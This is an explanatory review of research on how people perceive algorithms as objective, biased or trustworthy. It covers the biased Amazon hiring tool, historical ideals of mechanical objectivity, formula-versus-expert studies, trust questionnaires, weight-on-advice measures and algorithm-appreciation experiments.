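# Why people see algorithmic recommendations as objective or biased

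## What does it mean to call an algorithm objective, biased or trustworthy?

An algorithm is a computational procedure that turns data into a score, a recommendation or a decision. It can be as simple as a formula that adds up test results or as complex as a modern AI model. Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to sort job applications, all work that people used to do alone. Psychologists have compared the accuracy of formulas and experts for most of a century. More recently they have also studied whether people expect a computer to be more impartial than a person, whether they follow its advice, and whether they want organisations to use it. Much of that research concerns perceived objectivity, the belief that a judge, human or machine, decides logically, on the relevant facts and without favouring anyone.

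In 2014 a team at Amazon began writing software to read résumés and give each applicant between one and five stars, as Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Résumés lost points if they contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", or if the applicant had graduated from one of two all-women's colleges. They gained points for verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

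The models learned this pattern from the old résumés without anyone writing a rule against women. They applied it to everyone in the same way, so a woman who submitted the same résumé twice could expect the same low score both times. This consistency did not remove the bias. Amazon's engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but Dastin's anonymous sources said the models might still sort people unfairly in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified candidates, with results "almost at random", and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations, so nobody outside the company knows whether any woman was denied a job because of it.

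### Four meanings of "objective"

Someone who calls a decision objective may mean that it is consistent, so the same facts always produce the same verdict. They may mean that it is free of prejudice, so nobody loses out for belonging to a group. They may also mean that it is logical, following from relevant facts by defensible steps, or that it is accurate, so later events bear it out. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) argues that the modern word mixes ideas with separate histories, which is why people now apply it to "everything from empirical reliability to procedural correctness to emotional detachment".

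An invented case helps to pull the meanings apart. Suppose a firm wants to hire a bookkeeper, and a good bookkeeping test predicts who will make the fewest errors. Here are three ways the firm might choose:

| Way of choosing | Consistent? | Free of prejudice? | Logical? | Accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test score, minus 10 points for a career break | Yes | No: most applicants with breaks are mothers | Partly: the test already measures rusty skills | Mostly |
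| Highest last digit of the application number | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A manager who looks only at test scores, but misreads some when tired | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Anna scores 82 on the test and has spent two years at home with a child. Ben scores 76 and has no break. The first formula puts Anna at 72 and Ben at 76, so Ben would win every time the firm ran it. That is the wrong choice because Anna would make fewer errors. But if only 5 applicants in 100 have had a break, the formula still ranks the other 95 correctly against one another, and the firm could truthfully advertise it as consistent and accurate overall.

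A forecast can be accurate because other people are prejudiced. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) describes an algorithm from Austria's public employment service that predicted lower job chances for unemployed women than for men with the same characteristics. If employers treat women worse, that prediction may well be right. Whether it harms women then depends on how the service uses it, since a low score could lead the service to offer someone more help or to give up on them.

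### Mechanical objectivity

People expect machines to be impartial partly because of a nineteenth-century ideal that Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity, the idea that a machine can record the world without human interference. Their evidence comes from scientific atlases, the books of pictures that anatomists, botanists and others used to learn what to look for. Earlier atlas makers had been proud of their judgment in choosing or composing a typical specimen. Their successors came to fear that they were drawing what their theories led them to expect. They adopted the motto "Let nature speak for itself" and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, which they valued because machines had no theories or judgment.

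Some scientists accepted less accurate pictures for the sake of this ideal of objectivity. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of diseased organs in 1927, left the torn edges of his tissue samples in the pictures to show that he had not touched them up. Early photographs were often blurred and colourless, and a good drawing could be a better guide to the specimen. According to Daston and Galison, photographs appealed to scientists because they seemed to leave the scientist's will out of the picture.

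Making images mechanically never quite removed human judgment from them. When X-ray photographs began to appear in malpractice suits around 1900, surgeons pointed out that the picture changed with the position of the tube, the plate and the patient, and that a careless or dishonest operator could exaggerate a deformity. They worried that juries would still treat the images as infallible. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, superimposed portraits of criminals on a single plate to get the typical face of, say, a murderer without relying on an artist. The averaging was mechanical, but someone still had to choose the portraits. Amazon's hiring models had the same weakness, because they were trained on ten years of résumés that came mostly from men.

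This is why historians and philosophers reject mechanical objectivity as a description of how machines work. People choose what to record, set up the device and interpret the results, and Daston and Galison conclude that no technique ever rid the atlases of judgment. Pethig and Kroenung extend the point to algorithms, which rest on human choices made during development. They also observe that the old ideal still appeals to intuition, especially among lay people, who often trust the output of an opaque algorithm when they see human involvement as the weak point. The intuition has some basis, since fatigue and family ties don't affect a formula, but it is a mistake to conclude that the formula has no other faults.

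### Trust, reliance and support

A person who thinks an algorithm is objective may still not trust it, rely on it or support its use. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is a behaviour, which can mean following the system's recommendation or letting it make the decision. Support is approval of an organisation or government using an algorithm for a particular kind of decision.

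People can rely on an algorithm, support its use or believe it is impartial without doing all three. A loan officer whose bank requires her to follow a credit score relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. A taxpayer may support using an algorithm to pick returns for audit without ever dealing with it. A man with a bad driving record may believe that an insurer's algorithm is impartial and for that reason prefer to talk to a person.

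Researchers mostly measure trust and support with rating scales, but they can observe reliance directly. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, showed them advice and let them answer again. Someone who moves from 100 to 150 after reading advice of 200 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a "weight on advice" of 0.5. In the first experiment, the advice was always the true answer, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. Any difference in weight between the two groups therefore came from the label.

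Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person. Algorithm aversion means preferring or following a human over an algorithm that is at least as good. Researchers define aversion less consistently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) lists about two dozen definitions from earlier papers. Some describe a general dislike of algorithmic advice, and others describe giving up on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Filiz and colleagues would use the term only when people clearly know that the algorithm is better and still reject it.

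Their strictness makes sense, because a patient who picks a doctor over a diagnostic program without knowing the record of either has made no obvious error. The choice is harder to justify if the patient knows that the program is right more often. Filiz and colleagues call that a behavioural anomaly, which is reasonable in an experiment where only a cash prize is at stake. The label fits less clearly outside the laboratory, because a patient may also want somebody who can answer questions and take responsibility, which a success rate doesn't measure.

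### Formulas against experts

Whether people prefer experts or algorithms matters mainly because the two differ in accuracy. Evidence of this difference goes back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He simply counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favor or against him. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believed this was the earliest comparison of its kind. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such comparisons,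 and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that formulas can often predict well with equal weights instead of statistically estimated ones. At the University of Oregon, an equal-weight sum of graduate applicants' test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges correlated .48 with the ratings professors later gave them (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the formula's advantage is consistent with the rest of the literature.

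Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest summary of studies comparing statistical methods with human judgment, found that the statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had earlier described the same project, which covered 136 studies, and counted a win only if the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, statistical methods won in 64 studies, humans won in 8, and 64 were roughly ties. In most of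 the studies, the humans had all the information the statistical methods used, and more.

All of this concerns accuracy, which is measured against a particular standard. Dawes's standard was the opinion of professors. If those professors had marked women down, a formula fitted to their ratings could have scored well partly by doing the same, which is roughly what happened at Amazon. Accuracy also doesn't answer everyone's complaint. Dawes overheard a young woman call it "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. His reply was that an interview would not have told the department what she was like either. That addressed his concern with reducing mistakes, but not her wish to be seen in person.

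Current systems do much more than add up three numbers. In October 2026 Microsoft presented a diagnostic AI that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the study was peer-reviewed and the system also chose cheaper tests. But the comparison was a controlled simulation, and the gap could be quite different for ordinary complaints in a real clinic.

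Professionals can misjudge algorithmic tools even in their own field. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups, and AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%. About 60% of the recruiters surveyed had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. The increase was not what these recruiters had expected, but it does not prove that the firm hired better people, because offers reflect recruiters' own judgment.

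### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence on such beliefs comes from vignette experiments. Participants read a short invented story in which researchers vary one detail at random, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from that detail. Filiz and colleagues gave each participant one of six stories about a business that could assign a task, such as reading MRI scans or choosing recipes, to an algorithm or to human experts. In every story, the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Participants earned €4 if the task succeeded, so choosing the algorithm was worth 40 cents more on average. Many vignette studies don't tie payment to the choice, so they record only what people say they would do.

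Researchers often use an effect size called d to compare results across studies with different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If one group rates an algorithm's fairness at 5.0 out of 7 on average after one story, another group rates it at 4.4 after a different story, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' answers overlap a lot. If ratings follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a random person from the higher group gives a higher rating than a random person from the lower group only about 64% of the time.

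## How do researchers measure perceived objectivity, trust and support?

A half-point difference on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret without knowing the question. Several studies measure perceived objectivity with the same few statements, which psychologists first wrote for people to describe themselves. Uhlmann and Cohen used them in 2007 in experiments on hiring discrimination, asking participants whether they agreed, for example, that they tried to do what seemed reasonable and logical and that their decision making was rational and objective.

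Uhlmann and Cohen used the statements to make people think about their own objectivity before judging a job applicant. In one experiment, men with strong gender stereotypes who had just answered the statements rated male applicants higher than female ones. Their proposed explanation is that people who feel objective trust whatever comes to mind, including a stereotype.

### The objectivity scale

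Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, tried the same thing with age. Their 1,590 participants, volunteers on a research website, read about a man, aged either 31 or 54, who was applying to be marketing manager at a trendy company. Participants who first answered the objectivity statements rated the younger man 4.23 out of 6 and the older man 3.95. Those who judged the applicant before answering the statements rated the two almost alike, at 4.00 and 4.07. Another group, which began with statements about occasionally being biased, also rated the younger man higher, at 4.18 compared with 3.97.

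These effects are small, and the explanation for them is less certain than the effects themselves. Answering the statements first did not raise people's average rating of their own objectivity. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, it was 1.38 for those who answered before the hiring decision and 1.39 for those who answered after it. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the questions reinforced an existing belief, since 96% of people agreed at least slightly that they were objective. That may be right, but the scores don't show it. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a repeat of one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, conducted with male university students in Japan, found no significant effects.

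Even if the priming effect turns out to be weak, later studies that use the scale still measure only what people believe about a judge. Someone who claims to be objective can prefer the younger applicant, and an algorithm can discriminate even when people rate it as objective.

In their third study, Pethig and Kroenung asked participants how far they had expected an algorithm's judgment to be reasonable and logical, to consider all of the facts objectively, to rest on logical analysis, and to be rational and objective. Participants rated both the algorithm and a human manager, in random order, from 1 to 11 on each item. Subtracting the manager's average from the algorithm's gives relative algorithmic objectivity. For example, a woman who gives the algorithm 9, 8, 8 and 7 (an average of 8) and the manager 6 on every item has a relative algorithmic objectivity of 2.

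Subtracting the manager's rating from the algorithm's makes sense when people have to choose between the two, but it hides how highly they rate each one. Someone who rates the algorithm 4 and the manager 2 gets a score of 2, even though she thinks badly of both. The difference can also rise only because people think less of the manager. This matters for Pethig and Kroenung's study because they varied the manager's sex and told everyone the same thing about the algorithm.

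A more basic problem is that the items mix logic with impartiality. Three of the four mention logic or reason, and none mentions prejudice, favouritism or equal treatment. Lindner and colleagues used a version with a fifth item, about weighing all the relevant evidence even-handedly, which came closer to impartiality.

Suppose a recruiter knows that Amazon's résumé models took points off for the word "women's". She might agree that the models were logical, in the sense that they calculated their results from the data, and give 9 to both items about logic. She might also deny that they considered the facts objectively or were rational and objective, and give 3 to each of those items. Her average would be 6, the midpoint of the scale, which is the same score as someone with no opinion.

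In practice few people seem to answer like this recruiter. Researchers check whether items hang together with Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. If the items all have the same spread of answers, the formula is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give 2 / 2.5, or 0.8, and many researchers would be content with that.

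Pethig and Kroenung report an alpha of 0.95 for the ratings of the human and 0.91 for those of the algorithm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, used nearly the same four items to ask about algorithms for hiring and bail, and also got 0.95. With four items, an alpha of 0.95 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.83. Items that correlate this closely measure something consistently, but they are close to being one question asked four times, so the last three add little to the first.

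The five self-descriptions in the age study had an alpha of 0.86, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.55. Perhaps people draw finer distinctions about their own minds than about a machine they have just read about in one paragraph. The comparison is rough, though, because nearly everyone rated themselves highly, and a narrow range of answers lowers correlations.

A high alpha doesn't explain why the answers agree. Participants may think that a prejudiced judgment is an illogical one, or they may form a general impression of the algorithm and apply it to every item. Lima and colleagues varied what they told participants about whom an algorithm favoured. In the hiring study, this information accounted for about the same share of the variation in objectivity ratings as in fairness ratings (19% by their measure). People therefore seem to read impartiality into items that don't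 mention it, although a general good or bad impression could also explain the result, since ratings of trust and support changed too. Adding a separate item on whether the algorithm treats people alike regardless of group would help distinguish these explanations.

### Single questions

Lima and colleagues measured the other three attitudes with one question each. They measured fairness by asking, "How fair is it for job candidates that the algorithm makes recommendations?" They measured trust by asking how much participants trusted the algorithm to make good-quality recommendations, and support by asking how much participants supported or opposed the algorithm making recommendations.

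The trust question is about quality, so someone can trust an algorithm they consider unfair. For example, an employer might believe that a program picks excellent bookkeepers but turns away too many mothers. He could rate it high on trust and low on fairness, and averaging the two ratings would hide the difference between them.

The support question doesn't name an alternative to the algorithm, so two people who agree completely about what the algorithm does could still answer differently. One may oppose it because she imagines a careful recruiter doing the job instead, while the other supports it because he is thinking of the manager who once turned him down. Relative algorithmic objectivity avoids this because people also rate a particular human, but it has the problems that come with subtracting one rating from the other.

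Single questions are quick to answer, so participants are less likely to get bored and answer carelessly. But researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, from one item, and if a participant misreads the question, no other items offset the error.

### Trust in the control room

Most questionnaires about trust in machines come from a different line of research, which began with studies of people who supervise automated equipment. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir, an engineering psychologist, proposed that the theory of trust between people could explain when operators leave a machine to run itself. Some of that theory came from psychologists who studied romantic partners and thought that trust grew in stages, from finding a partner predictable, to finding them dependable, to having faith in them.

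Muir and Moray tested these ideas in 1996 with a computer simulation of an industrial process. Operators could control the process by hand or leave parts of it to the automation, and they rated their trust during the simulation. Their ratings had a high positive correlation with their use of the automation. They also checked on the automation less when they trusted it more, which saves effort but is dangerous if the automation is unreliable.

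The stages of trust borrowed from research on couples have held up less well. Muir and Moray's results suggested that trust in a machine depends first on faith, then on dependability and then on predictability, roughly the reverse of the order for couples. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and a simulated pasteuriser, and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

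John Lee and Neville Moray also measured operators' confidence in their own ability. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's thesis, describes four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. Based on how operators responded to faults, Lee and Moray suggested a model in which the choice between manual and automatic control depends on both trust and self-confidence. If two operators both rate their trust in the automation at 7 out of 10, but one rates her confidence in manual control at 9 and the other rates his at 4, she will probably run the plant manually and he probably won't.

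*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did just before severe accidents in a simulation. Operators took over by hand when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automation when disturbances spoiled their manual control. The rest kept working by hand, even when this led to catastrophic failure.

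Researchers in this tradition did not need to measure impartiality. A pump controller, for example, cannot favour one person over another, so its operator mainly worries about whether it will work. This may be why the questionnaires they developed include so few questions about bias, even though researchers now use them to study systems that rank job applicants or defendants.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude that affects reliance, and they divide the grounds for it into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how well, process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it for. A loan applicant might ask whether a bank's credit score predicts repayment, whether it combines relevant facts sensibly, and whether the bank made it to identify safe borrowers or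 to sell expensive loans.

Logic clearly belongs under process, but impartiality doesn't fit under any single category. If people get a lower score for living in a poor district, the fault could lie in the process, because it uses district as a crude stand-in for income, or in the purpose, because the bank wants fewer customers there. The applicant may care which it is, since the first explanation makes the bank look careless and the second makes it look hostile.

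Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, based on a review of 127 experiments, divides trust in automation by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload or risk, and learned trust comes from experience with a system or from what someone has heard about it. A general belief that computers are impartial fits dispositional trust, while a news story about a sexist hiring tool would affect learned trust. A researcher who asks about objectivity only once, after a vignette, measures a mixture of the two.

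### The twelve-item checklist

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation from a list of words. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), they objected that earlier researchers had written questions to suit their own theories, and they wanted to learn from ordinary speakers what trust consists of. A journal article in 2000 made the resulting scale well known.

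The researchers began with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English sorted these and wrote their own descriptions of trust, which supplied more words. The researchers then dropped words that seemed ambiguous or irrelevant, leaving 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, either between people, between people and automated systems, or in general. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95, so the researchers concluded that the two were opposites. They kept the 30 words with the strongest ratings, half of them positive and half negative.

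Finally, 30 people each rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of these words. Ten of them did so while thinking of automated systems, rating, for instance, how similar "love" was to "sneaky". The researchers then based 12 statements on a cluster analysis, which groups words that people rate as alike. Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity.

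"Biased" was one of the 96 words but did not make the final 30, and "Reciprocate with fairness" was dropped in the first round. The checklist also has no statement about reasoning or logic, and its closest statement to impartiality is "The system has integrity". A manager could rate Amazon's hiring tool as highly dependable, reliable and familiar without considering whether it treated women fairly.

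Two other scales come somewhat closer to measuring perceived objectivity. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 human-computer trust scale covers reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Its items include whether the system uses appropriate methods and analyses problems consistently. Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which they developed for robots, separates trust in a machine's capacity from moral trust. People rate the machine on words such as "competent", "reliable", "sincere" and "principled", and can say that a word doesn't fit a machine.

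| Measure | Reasoning | Impartiality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectivity scale (four items) | Three items on logic or reason | Only through "objective" and "objectively" |
| Trust checklist of Jian and colleagues | None | "Integrity" is the nearest |
| Human-computer trust scale | Appropriate methods, consistent analysis | None |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Competence and skill, but not logic | Ethical conduct and integrity, but nothing on bias as such |

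People can give a machine a high score for moral trust for reasons other than impartiality, such as its honesty with its user. Researchers who want to know how perceived impartiality relates to trust therefore have to measure the two separately.

### Checking the trust scales

The checklist became popular despite weak evidence for it. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the checklist, gave it 46% because its original article met 6 of 13 standards for developing a questionnaire. The article did not define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. The reviewers also noted that participants had rated single words, whereas the final checklist consists of sentences, and it was unclear whether anyone had tested the sentences.

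*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the missing tests. In each of its first two studies, 270 Americans read about an AI system and then filled in the checklist. In the first study, the system was a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helped to choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, and it performed either well or badly. Participants trusted the systems that performed well far more (d between 1.6 and 1.9). The scale's alpha was 0.94. A 12-item scale can reach that with an average correlation between items of only about 0.57, so its items overlap much less than the four objectivity items do.

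The second study used a flight-booking app instead of the medical one and varied integrity, meaning whether the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Trust scores again differed sharply, with d between 1.5 and about 2.5, so the checklist does detect unfairness. But a researcher can't tell from an average of 3 out of 7 whether people think a system is incompetent or unfair, and those problems would need quite different remedies.

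McGrath and colleagues also found, as earlier analyses had, that the answers formed two groups, one of mostly negative items and one of mostly positive ones. This casts some doubt on the original conclusion that trust and distrust are opposites. A patient may have confidence in a diagnostic app and still be wary of it, knowing that one mistake could be serious. The split could also come from the wording, since people often respond differently to negative statements. Either way, researchers should look at the two groups separately before averaging all 12 items.

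Even a validated trust scale may not measure the same thing as another trust scale. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the checklist with a questionnaire that other researchers had adapted from Madsen and Gregor's to fit Lee and See's theory, and finds that the two measure different constructs. If one experiment finds that explanations raise trust and another finds that they don't, the reason could simply be that they used different questionnaires. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30 separate scales, besides many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies.

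Twelve items are also too many for tracking trust while a person works with a system, because each interruption may change that trust. McGrath and colleagues therefore selected three items and tested them in two more studies, where the short form gave similar results to the long one.

### Measuring what people do

When researchers observe reliance on numerical estimates, they usually calculate the weight on advice:

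weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman first guesses that a jar holds 100 coins. An algorithm says 140, and she changes her answer to 130. She has moved 30 coins toward an estimate that was 40 coins away, so her weight on advice is 30 / 40, or 0.75. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1.

The formula can give weights outside the range from 0 to 1. If she had gone up to 150, her weight would be 1.25, and if she had reacted against the advice by dropping to 90, it would be −0.25. Researchers have to decide whether to keep such values, limit them to that range, or leave them out. When the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero, so someone who already agreed with the algorithm gets no score. When the advice is very close to the first guess, even a small change can produce a large weight.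 With a first guess of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103 would give a weight of 3.

The same average weight can also result from very different reactions. In a group with a mean weight of 0.5, everyone might have moved halfway toward the algorithm's estimate, or half might have copied it while the other half ignored it. A company deciding whether to show its staff an algorithm's forecasts would want to know which had happened.

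Weight on advice measures influence, which can have several causes. Someone who has no idea how many coins fit in a jar may accept any advice, which is the same self-confidence problem that arose with the pasteurisation plant. Comparing randomly assigned groups, as in the crowd-counting study, avoids this problem, but a single participant's weight could reflect either trust in the algorithm or doubt about the first guess.

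When a decision involves no number that people can adjust, researchers can let them choose between an algorithm and a human. In Pethig and Kroenung's first study, unemployed participants chose which one would evaluate their job prospects, and could earn a 50-cent bonus for being rated above another participant. The bonus gives participants a stake in the choice, but it also gives them a reason to pick the evaluator they expect to favour them, even a biased one. Choosing the algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a participant thinks it is more objective.

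### From stated trust to behaviour

Muir and Moray's operators acted much as their trust ratings would suggest. They could switch the automation on or off at any time and saw the consequences, which made it especially likely that trust would guide their behaviour. There is less reason to expect such a close match when someone answers a questionnaire once and makes a decision later. For example, a driver may trust a parking system completely but still park manually because they enjoy it. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examine whether the checklist itself skews people's answers. They acknowledge that trust may not perfectly predict reliance, although designers routinely treat trust as a goal.

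Even validation studies often don't measure behaviour. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, trust scores and a few background variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system. But the participants had never used the car or the medical app they were rating. They read a short description, rated their trust in the system, and then said whether they would follow its recommendations. Some of the relationship between trust and intention probably comes from people wanting to give consistent answers to two similar sets of questions a minute apart.

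It also matters whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Researchers can't tell this from any of these scales alone, because they also need to measure the system's performance.

### Mediation analysis

Many studies in this field propose that a detail of the situation makes an algorithm seem more objective, which in turn makes people prefer it. Researchers usually test this with mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through a middle step, called the mediator (here, perceived objectivity), and the part that doesn't.

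In Pethig and Kroenung's third study, each woman read that either an algorithm or a human manager could assess her application. The manager was a man for some participants and a woman for others. On a seven-point scale, the women's preference for the algorithm was about half a point stronger when the manager was a man. The researchers then estimated how much of this difference was explained by relative algorithmic objectivity. Having a male rather than a female manager raised relative objectivity by 0.868 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.328-point stronger preference for the algorithm. The product of these numbers, about 0.28, is the indirect effect, and the remaining 0.21 or so is the direct effect.

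To judge how certain the 0.28 was, they drew 20,000 new samples at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the product each time. The middle 94% of the results ran from 0.002 to 0.573. Researchers normally report a 95% interval, which would be slightly wider and could include zero. Pethig and Kroenung call the result marginally significant. They also describe it as full mediation because the direct effect was not significant, but the estimated direct effect was 0.21, three-quarters the size of the indirect effect.

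A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not fix the main difficulty, which is that the study did not randomly assign the women's beliefs about objectivity. It did randomly assign which manager each woman read about, so the 0.868 estimates a causal effect. The 0.328 is a correlation between two of the women's answers, and something else could have caused both.

Suppose half of the participants like technology. They rate the algorithm 3 points more objective than the human and their preference for it at 5. The other half rate it 1 point less objective than the human and their preference for it at 3. The two halves differ by 4 points in relative objectivity and 2 points in preference, so preference rises by 0.5 for each point of objectivity. A mediation analysis would count that 0.5 as the effect of perceived objectivity, even if persuading people that the algorithm was more objective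 would not change anyone's preference.

The women's preference could also have shaped their objectivity ratings, because they stated it first and rated objectivity on the following pages. Some may have chosen the algorithm for another reason and then described it as more objective. People do rationalize their choices in this way. In the age study, participants who had already made the hiring decision admitted to slightly less bias than those who hadn't, which Lindner and colleagues attributed to defensiveness about the decision.

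Asking about objectivity first would remove that problem but might create another, since just answering such questions seemed to change hiring decisions in the same study. A better approach is to vary the supposed cause directly, for example by telling a randomly chosen group of people that an algorithm treats groups equally and telling the rest that it doesn't. Lima and colleagues did this, and support changed with the information. But perceived fairness, perceived objectivity and trust changed too, so the experiment can't show which of those beliefs made people support or oppose the algorithm.

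## Do people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people?

The belief that people distrust algorithms long rested mostly on anecdotes. Meehl wrote in 1954 that experts were sceptical when researchers told them a formula could beat their judgment, and other psychologists passed on similar stories until the idea was widely accepted in the field. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested this belief by giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person.

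In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that 163 was the average estimate from an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people (weight on advice of 0.45 and 0.30, d = 0.42). At those averages, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would have changed their guess to 174 with the algorithm label and 177 with the human one.

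Logg and colleagues then moved to tasks that seem less suited to a computer. In one, participants forecast where ten songs would rank on the next Billboard Hot 100. In another, they predicted how attractive and funny a particular man or woman would find someone in a photograph. The difference between the labels hardly changed in either task.

| Task | Human source | Weight on the algorithm | Weight on the human source |
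| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man's weight | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song positions | 275 earlier participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, new sample | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate | One person picked at random from 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Giving human advice less weight is sensible when it comes from a single stranger. The song and matchmaking results are harder to explain that way, because participants with the human label learned that the advice came from 275 or 48 people. Those who read only that "an algorithm" had made the estimate still gave the advice more weight than participants with the human label did.

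These results differed from what researchers in the field expected. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited mostly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the results. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning $100. On average, the researchers expected participants to give people's advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.11 less. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

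Participants gave too little weight to advice from both people and algorithms. Someone who has made one guess and hears one stranger's guess should usually average the two, which gives the stranger's guess a weight of 0.5. The algorithm's advice was an average of 314 guesses, which is so much better than a single guess that it deserves a weight close to 1. In the experiment that told participants how many guesses each source's advice was based on, they gave the stranger a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They preferred the algorithm but underused its advice more, falling short by about 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the stranger.

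### One's own judgment

A manager with a sales forecast usually has to choose between the forecast and her own hunch, not between the forecast and a stranger's opinion. To study that choice, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate how an American state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's estimate or a human one. When the human estimate was another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people thought more highly of themselves than of another participant.

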